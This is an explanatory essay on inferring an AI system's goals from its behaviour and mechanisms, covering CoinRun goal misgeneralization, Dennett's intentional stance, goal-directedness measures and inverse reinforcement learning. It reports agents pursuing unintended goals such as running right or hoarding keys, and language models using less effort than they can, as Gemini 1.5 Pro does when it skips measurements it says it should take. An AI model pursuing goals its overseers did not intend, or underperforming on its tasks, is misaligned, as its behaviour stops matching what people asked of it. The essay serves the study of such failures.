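# Inferring an AI Model's Goals from an Explanation of What It Did

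## What it means to explain what a model did, and why

Inferring the goals of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means using evidence about what the model did to work out what, if anything, it was trying to bring about. An investigator may have every output, a written record of the intermediate steps and a partial map of the model's internal computation. The investigator can use these to build a process explanation, which identifies the inputs, steps or mechanisms that produced an output without mentioning a goal. A goal explanation accounts for an action by the goal the system was pursuing, where a goal is an outcome at which the system's behaviour aims. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it takes to have a goal, and about when, if ever, a process explanation is enough to support a goal explanation.

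### The coin and the end of the level

The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system, over many attempts, towards whatever behaviour scores well under a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. Here the agent got ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

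After training on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent finished them competently. But "get the coin" and "go right" require the same moves in all those levels, so no recording of its play on them, however long, could be evidence for one goal over the other. This is an example of underdetermination, where the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin elsewhere. The agent generally ran past it to the far end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. It sometimes collected the coin, but a character that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The problem is easy to fix, at least in this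 game. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and in another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) still cite this example as a precedent for models that produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, alongside a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

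### What it did

An account of what the agent did may cover only its output (the moves it made or, for a language model, the text or command it produced). It may also cover the steps that led to that output. Current language models write out reasoning before or between their actions, so many of these steps can be in words. This text is called the chain of thought, and it is hard to tell whether it gives the model's reason for acting.

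A third kind of account describes the internal mechanism. It comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. The coin agent had two parts: a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given screen, and an actor, which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates across 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps, which trace an estimate back to the pixels that influenced it, highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic therefore seemed to assign high value to the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had also been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. Instead,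 it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Someone who examined only the critic would have described part of the mechanism correctly but wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

Finally, "what it did" can include what the system would do in situations it has not met. A system's policy is the rule that maps each situation to what the system does there, and any record of behaviour is only a sample from it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, sampled policies on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, with one goal object at a time, and then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Although training had not prepared the agents to choose, their choices were fairly coherent. A single score for each object correctly predicted, for about 90% of held-out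 pairs, which of the two an agent would pick more often. Agents trained on one object and later on another also kept some of their preference for the earlier object's features.

Whether an explanation of what a model did reveals its goal depends on how much the explanation covers. The model's moves in the training levels fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end. A fuller account of the policy distinguishes between these goals, even for someone who has never looked inside the network. In this case, examining the mechanism first suggested the wrong object.

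Explanations also differ in vocabulary. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical treatment of explainable AI, holds that a computer's behaviour can be explained physically, by the magnetisation of its hardware, mathematically, by strings of binary digits, or rationally, by the goal state that such a string represents, and that these explanations are equally legitimate. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that anyone can derive the rational explanation from the other two.

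### Why it did it

There are three ways to explain why the agent ran past the coin. We can give the cause, which is that the network computed "right" as its next move from the pixels it received. We can give the history, which is that training had strengthened running right because it led to ten points. Or we can say that the agent did it in order to reach the end of the level, which is the only one of these explanations that mentions a goal.

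In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI: what engineering methods gave a machine its behaviour, what internal mechanism causes it, what incentives shaped the dominant kinds of model, and what purpose the machine serves or what effect it has. Even an answer to the last question would not identify the system's own goal, because a program that scores loan applications, for example, serves the bank's purposes whether or not it has any goals itself.

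The easiest mistake is to infer a model's goal from its training history. Training selected the coin agent's behaviour for getting coins, but the agent was evidently not after coins. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the reward came only from opening chests, each of which needed a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportion, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, although they had been only an instrumental goal, a means of opening chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures this by counting the keys an agent carries. Where the agent can reach at most three chests, carrying more than three keys suggests that it puts too much weight on collecting them.

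The training record can also fail to show which of several goals a model learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. The reward can't explain either preference, because training never rewarded one feature without the other. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends this point to more capable systems, arguing that rival predictions of what they will want, from reward itself to some almost arbitrary long-term goal, all describe motives that would produce behaviour fit to survive training.

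*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) offers a way to distinguish the question about goals from other "Why?" questions. It defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) separates that sense from two others. "Why?" may ask for evidence (they are serving french fries; the sign said so), a cause (the lights went out; a fuse blew), or a reason (he left the lecture; he needed more coffee). Something that happened before the action can be either a cause or a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause, while "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a reason.

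In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into a house's supply, and someone has poisoned the water. He is moving his arm, pumping, replenishing the supply and, if he is party to the plot, poisoning the inhabitants. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. He is also beating out a rhythm with the clicking of the pump, but if asked why, he may reply that he did not know he was, and then the question does not apply. The same movements are therefore intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Intent is the goal with which an agent takes a particular action, so we have to specify a description of the action when we ask about it.

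Anscombe's test applies only partly to machines. It relies on people ordinarily knowing what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. Speaks objects that self-deceived people act intentionally while mistaken about their reasons, and the coin agent cannot answer questions at all. An explanation of a machine's behavior can still take the same form as a person's answer, which gives an outcome and the order of means that leads to it. Anscombe also denied that a motive is a cause, but philosophers who take reasons to be causes disagree.

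### When an explanation is enough

Saying that a process explanation is sufficient for a goal explanation may mean that it entails the goal, so that if the explanation is true, the system cannot have a different goal or no goal at all. It may also mean only that the explanation makes one goal much more probable than the alternatives, which is the standard that detectives and most scientists accept.

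Langosco and colleagues give the modest kind a formula, which is Bayes' rule applied to goals. Let R be a candidate reward function, here used to describe what the system seems to want and not to train it, and let τ be a stretch of observed behaviour. Then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

The probability of a goal after the observation is proportional to how strongly the goal predicts the behaviour, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. In the training levels, "coin" and "right" predict the behaviour equally well, so the odds between them don't change. Once the coin is moved, the two goals predict different behaviour. Suppose a coin-seeker misses a reachable coin in 5% of levels, while a right-runner, which picks up coins only by accident, misses in 45%. Each miss then multiplies the odds in favour of "right" by nine, and each coin collected multiplies the odds in favour of "coin"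 by about 1.7. If the agent is a right-runner, a couple of dozen levels should be enough to tell which of the two goals it has. Those levels wouldn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", since a solid wall stops both at the same place.

The rival explanations ought to include the possibility that the model has no goal. The same formalism compares goal-directed agents with "devices", which are fixed rules from observation to action with no objective. On a 20-by-20 grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced a path that led efficiently to a target's former location, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers constructed the paths to fit the categories. They also concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation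 quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### How readily observers supply a purpose

People bring strong priors to explaining behavior. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people seven clips each from a set of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, and asked them about one blue car. The researchers called it a self-driving car to half the participants and just a car to the other half. In one of four prompts, they asked only for a description of the car's actions. Even so, 138 of the 361 answers to that prompt (38%) contained phrases of purpose, such as a remark that the car waited "for pedestrians to cross".

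Another 382 people then rated 986 answers to the remaining prompts, which had asked for explanations. They rated an explanation as better and more trustworthy the more it seemed to them to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this predicted their ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. They found explanations of the self-driving car no less purposeful than explanations of the ordinary car.

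The 38% figure is rough. It comes from a keyword search, in which the most common match was "wait to", and the researchers had told the writers where the car was going, which encourages them to mention destinations. A satisfying explanation is also not always correct, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether mentioning a purpose helps anyone predict what a vehicle will do. Still, the finding is a reason for caution, because a plain report of what a model did may already contain the goal that someone later infers from it. For example, "the agent ignored the coin" suggests that the agent had noticed the coin.

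### Four positions

Removing such language leaves the question of what, if anything, would make a goal explanation true. There are four main positions. The first is that a goal is a pattern in behaviour, so a system has a goal when treating it as an agent with that goal (what Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance) reliably predicts what it does. The second is that behaviour cannot determine a goal, because incompatible goals can fit the same behaviour equally well. The third is that goals are internal causes, so a system has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and drives behaviour towards it, and finding the goal means examining the mechanism. The fourth is that language models have no goals, so a complete process explanation of their behaviour leaves nothing out.

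## The view that a goal is a pattern in behaviour

On the first of these positions, someone who knew a system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, would know everything about its goals. The coin agent's training levels left its goal open only because they covered too few situations. If we knew that the agent would run right in every level anyone could build, it is hard to see what would be left to ask about whether it was really after coins. People also treat animals this way, judging that a dog wants a ball from its behaviour, without examining its brain.

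### Predicting a chess computer

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as its makers intended. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

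Predicting a chess computer's moves from the intentional stance requires only a knowledge of chess. In Dennett's example, you predict that the computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want to. Such reasoning seldom picks out a single move, but perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the stance rules out most moves with very little work.

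Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. One worry is that this makes goals depend on the observer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had called a thing an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the worry by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would not need to attribute goals to us, which raises the question of whether, from their point of view, we would have any.

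Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict every motion of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other motions, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians have not noticed what all these motions have in common. An ordinary person who overhears one end of a phone call ("You're coming home early? And bringing the boss to dinner?") can predict that a car with two people in it will arrive within the hour. The Martians can predict this too, but they have to calculate the whole drive, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but their choice doesn't affect how well it predicts behaviour.

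### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with an idea from information theory. Take a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter description would specify every dot, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots", the picture contains a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A random picture has no shorter description. By the same test, a goal is real if "it is trying to do this", together with a list of the exceptions, is a shorter description of what a system does than a list of everything it does.

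The example that best supports the view is a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. Every cell follows the same rule at each step. If exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, it will be on next. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a configuration of these cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

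One observer could predict the next chess move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand generations. Another, who had recognised the chess player, could predict it by working out White's best move. Both can see every cell and know the only rule that governs them, so both have a complete process explanation. The first observer lacks only a better way of describing the same cells. If this chess player has the goal of checkmate, it is hard to say what could make that true except the pattern.

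Dennett doesn't think the pattern needs a matching structure inside the system. He quotes Anscombe, who thought it absurd to take an account of practical reasoning as a report of mental processes. She valued such an account because it describes "an order which is there" whenever people act with intentions. Selection can produce such an order, as it did in birds' wings, which conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

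### The job of charity

Behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, so an interpreter has to assign both at once. A man who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain. Or he may want to get wet and think that umbrellas attract water. The interpreter needs some way to exclude the second interpretation. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who each published an essay called "Radical Interpretation" in the 1970s, use the principle of charity for this.

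Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. People accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both meaning and belief from the same evidence. To do this, the interpreter follows the principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right. Davidson regarded this assumption as necessary rather than generous. He argued that if we could not find a creature largely rational and right, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

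Lewis extended the principle to desires. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what would then determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One constraint is that Karl should believe and want what someone with his life history ought to, and another is that his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The man who thinks that umbrellas attract water meets the second constraint but not the first, since nothing in his experience could have taught him this. Lewis admitted that he could not prove the constraints sufficient, but wrote that if anyone showed they allowed two perfect solutions, this would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He rightly called this a credo. His starting point also includes the facts about Karl's brain, so he only partly supports the view that behaviour alone determines beliefs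 and desires.

Charity works less well the stranger the system is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses at what an animal wants, and an observer can use them to infer its beliefs. There is no such list for language models, so their beliefs and goals are both uncertain. A model that only produces text also has no behaviour apart from its assertions, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear what would show which assertion it believed. This difficulty is smaller for a model that can run commands and spend money.

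### From choices to a utility function

Economists have a stricter way of inferring goals from behaviour. Under a representation theorem, if a chooser's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the chooser always picks the option with the highest expected utility according to some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classic theorem of this kind in the 1940s.

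Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to bread, bread to nothing, and cheese to nothing. Any values for cheese, bread and nothing that run from highest to lowest fit these choices, whether 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. To narrow these values down, we have to offer gambles. Let cheese be worth 1 and nothing 0, and give the mouse a choice between bread for certain and a gamble that yields cheese with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. If it takes the bread whenever *p* is below 0.7 and the gamble whenever *p* is above 0.7, then bread is worth 0.7. We can now predict choices we have not seen. For example, the mouse should choose a 45% chance of cheese over a 60% chance of bread, because 0.45 is more than 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

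The theorem requires that the mouse can compare any two gambles, that its preferences do not run in circles, that there is always a tipping point like the 0.7, and that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles in the same proportion does not reverse its preference between them. The mouse then has a utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. A mouse that prefers cheese to bread, bread to nothing and nothing to cheese has circular preferences, so it has no utility function over those three outcomes. Brown and Young's maze agents come close to having a utility function, since a single score per object predicted most of their choices.

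To someone who thinks goals are patterns in behaviour, the theorem shows that wanting something involves little more than choosing consistently, but the conditions are demanding. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if its choices always maximise its utility and carry over perfectly to new environments, and if an observer who sees everything can design those environments at will. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. No animal meets them, so a useful version of the view has to allow agents to meet them to different degrees.

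### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's criterion into such a measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a candidate utility function U. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it. Together these policies describe what a system aiming at U would do at every level of competence, with no further assumptions about it. We then find the one that best predicts the system's actual policy π and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

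MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | s_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over those most random policies, and the sum is over the system's decisions D. s_D is what the system observes when it makes decision D, and n_D is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what the system does under its actual policy, and the logarithms are natural.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and makes one move. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The most random policies for this U move towards the cheese with probability

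e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β sets how reliably they do so, and β = 0 amounts to tossing a coin. The best predictor of this mouse has β = log 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For blind guessing the figure is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

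The score measures evidence, and it adds up over decisions. Twenty independent choices by the 80% mouse would score about 3.85 in total, which corresponds to odds of about 47 to 1 for this imperfect cheese-seeker over a mouse that moves at random.

If we replace U with its negation, so that the mouse's supposed goal is to avoid the cheese, the score stays at 0.19. This is because the comparison policies include ones that do worse than chance, so the same 80% policy now fits with β = −log 2. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would likewise score 0.69 as a cheese-seeker. In the representation theorem, by contrast, reversing the sign would reverse every prediction. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, whether that record is better or worse than chance. We can recover the direction by checking whether the mouse gets more cheese than a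 random one would. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying by the sign of this difference would build the check into the measure, but they leave it out for simplicity.

### Do language models try their best?

Measures like this confuse directedness with skill. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster is still trying to win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

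GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result),

with each result an average. The tasks involved stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the two tallest average 17. Suppose that a model measures well enough, when measuring is its only job, to build towers of 16.8 cm on average, but in fact builds towers of 16.2. Its score would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

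Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. The ranking of models was similar across all four main tasks and differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when they also had to work out the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well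 below what it was capable of.

These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that effort towards a goal can be a fairly stable trait, separate from skill, and an observer can measure it without looking inside the model. But Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A model that stops taking measurements early may tend to make little effort, or it may be pursuing something else that training rewarded, such as short answers.

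Arghal and colleagues looked for such a competing pull in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had to reach a goal square in a grid, one step at a time. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, as we would expect if the goal square was guiding it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. This resembles the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' key-gathering agent, except that nobody had trained GPT-OSS-20B on these grids. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the model slightly wanted the key or had merely assumed that a key in a maze must be for something.

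### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to refute any purely behavioural account of the mind. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

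A similar machine for goals would store a good move for every chess position. Such tables exist for endings with up to seven pieces, and chess programs use them to play those endings perfectly without search. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, the table has the goal of checkmate as much as a grandmaster does. *Le patternalisme de Dennett* (Engel, 1995) makes the related complaint that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak for the role he gives it, and that he avoids explaining exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical ones.

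The usual reply is that Block's machine could not hold an hour's conversation, because its table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Dennett observes that when engineers add even ten percent more inputs or behaviours to a system, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. A compact, fast system that copes with an open-ended range of situations must therefore be organised economically inside, and good behaviour across that range is evidence of that organisation. This is enough for investigating real systems, since a neural network has far too few parameters to be Block's table. But Block needed only a machine that was possible in principle. If such a machine would have no goals, then behaviour is at best very good evidence of a goal, and having a goal consists in something else.

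A defender can also appeal to the table's origin. Programmers compute chess endings by working backwards from checkmate, so each entry is there because it leads to mate. Block himself credited his machine's intelligence to its programmers. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the claim that only behaviour matters, because it relies on how the behaviour came about. To keep that claim, a defender would have to accept that the table has the goal, odd as that sounds.

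### Goals that come too cheaply

Dennett points out that if successful prediction were enough to show that something has goals, a lectern might have them. If we assume that the lectern in his lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so the intentional stance added no predictive power. The lectern also fails the test from *Real Patterns*, because "it stays put" is a shorter description of its behaviour than any that mentions what it wants.

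Thermostats are harder to exclude, and Dennett doesn't try to. He attributes about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires to a thermostat, and sees only differences of degree between it and a person. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, which allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A hungry animal may dig, climb or wait by a hole, and only the aim of getting food connects these actions. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, and "it closes the switch when the air is cold" covers every case. This seems a better place to draw the line, though the line will still be blurred.

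Formal measures of goal-directedness can also attribute goals trivially. For any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every such system is maximally directed at its own actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it produces would reveal very little. They avoid the problem by scoring utility functions over other variables, such as the state of the environment. One could also penalise complicated utility functions.

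Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a deeper objection. They argue that every mouse is optimal in a grid with no cheese, because wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. MEG gives such a mouse zero, because no system can score above zero for an outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score available there. Zero still seems right, because the mouse's movements are no evidence either way about whether it likes cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is none. The objection is stronger in Rajcic and Søgaard's case of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, where the score depends on whether the modeller counts falling in from the left and from the right as the same outcome.

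### How finely to specify the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise what they call the demarcation problem. Whatever goal we attribute, we can add a further condition to get another goal that fits the behaviour we have seen. A tennis player may want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin, and a mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry.

Observing more behaviour often helps to distinguish between possible goals. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, won some games by tiny margins because it gave up points whenever doing so made victory more certain. A program with the goal of winning by as much as possible would not have played like that. The same method works for a thermostat in a living room. When the doors are open, "keep this room at 20 degrees" and "keep the house at 20 degrees" predict much the same behaviour. If someone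 closes the doors and chills the bedroom, the boiler stays off, which fits "this room" but not "the house". But "keep the air next to the sensor at 20 degrees" fits even better, because a warm hand over the sensor can keep the boiler off when the room is cold.

The formal measures tend to pick the narrowest goal that fits. MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a goal region, which they widened from one square to four. As the region grew, the task became easier and the agent's score for the true reward fell, because success was weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained its behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares and so appeared to want only those. Blocking those squares might have revealed the wider goal, but their measure, MEG, covers only the situations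 that the system actually meets. They also proved that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will score at least as high for the nearer outcome. The score alone therefore cannot show whether the nearer outcome is the system's goal or a means to the distant one.

Dennett answers that the problem shrinks as systems become richer. A bare thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. If it also has eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it is hard to imagine that it could be controlling anything other than heat. Codebreakers rely on the same effect, because the longer the intercepted text, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense. In practice only one interpretation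 is left, though Dennett concedes that others are always possible in principle.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each reflects how well a system fits somebody's model of it. This is half right. The behaviour doesn't determine which outcomes we should consider, but once we have chosen them, how well a goal predicts the behaviour is as objective as any other statistical measure.

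Dennett and Davidson disagree about how much this matters. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ in substance. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do and are right equally often where they disagree, but they make opposite predictions about whether she will take her own life. Whichever observer is wrong can treat the error as noise, as both have done with smaller errors, and continue to predict her behaviour as well as the other does. According to Dennett, there may then be no fact about which of them has described what Ella really wanted.

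## The view that behaviour cannot fix a goal

Dennett treats it as unusual that Brown's and Jones's readings of Ella fit her behaviour equally well. Those who hold that behaviour cannot fix a goal think this is normal, and that the goals that fit can be opposites, such as wanting something and wanting to avoid it. Their argument is clearest in its mathematical form, which comes from attempts to build machines that learn what people want by watching them.

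### Working backwards from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward function under which that policy would be the best available, which reverses the usual problem of finding a policy that scores well on a given reward function. Researchers want the reward function because it should still apply when the surroundings change. A recording of someone driving in one town is of limited use for predicting how they would drive in another, but we could work that out if we knew how much they cared about speed, comfort and pedestrians.

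Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Let R list the reward for being in each state of a finite world. Let P_π hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same probabilities for some action a. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step away compared with the same reward now. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

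(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent keeps following the observed policy. The condition is therefore that no single departure from the policy would lead to states where this total is higher on average.

Suppose an agent chooses at each step which of two rooms to be in, and always chooses the right-hand one. The condition then requires only that the right-hand room be worth at least as much as the left-hand one. Values of 1 for the right-hand room and 0 for the left-hand one satisfy it, as do 100 and 99. So do 0 and 0, because the agent then loses no reward by choosing either room. A reward function that is zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour, including that of an agent with strong preferences.

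Ng and Russell added rules of thumb for choosing among candidate reward functions. They preferred those under which the observed policy does much better than the next best action, and those with small rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These are sensible ways to choose an explanation, but nothing in the agent's behaviour supports them.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

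Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. But no experiment can rule out the zero reward function, so they exclude it by assuming that the agent wants something.

Experiments can reduce the remaining ambiguity. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. The experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by moving the walls. The agent then heads for y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. From this, the experimenter can also infer something about how much the agent values each square.

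An experimenter who could make any action lead anywhere could recover the whole reward function. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states by offering choices between pairs. It then compares every other state with a gamble between those two, as we did with the mouse's bread. It works on all the states at once, so about 20 experiments would be enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within a hundredth of the difference between the worst and the best. Amin and Singh concede that such control is unrealistic. They also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5, on average, for its least accurate square.

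Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show why one environment is not enough. Their agent is not a perfect maximiser. It takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness λ. Let π(a|s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) the probability that this leads to state s′. We can then choose any function v that gives each state a value, and exactly one reward function,

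f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

will both produce the observed policy and make v(s) the agent's actual prospects from each state. The sum is over the possible next states. Counting gives the same result. With ten states and four actions there are 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves ten free, one for each state.

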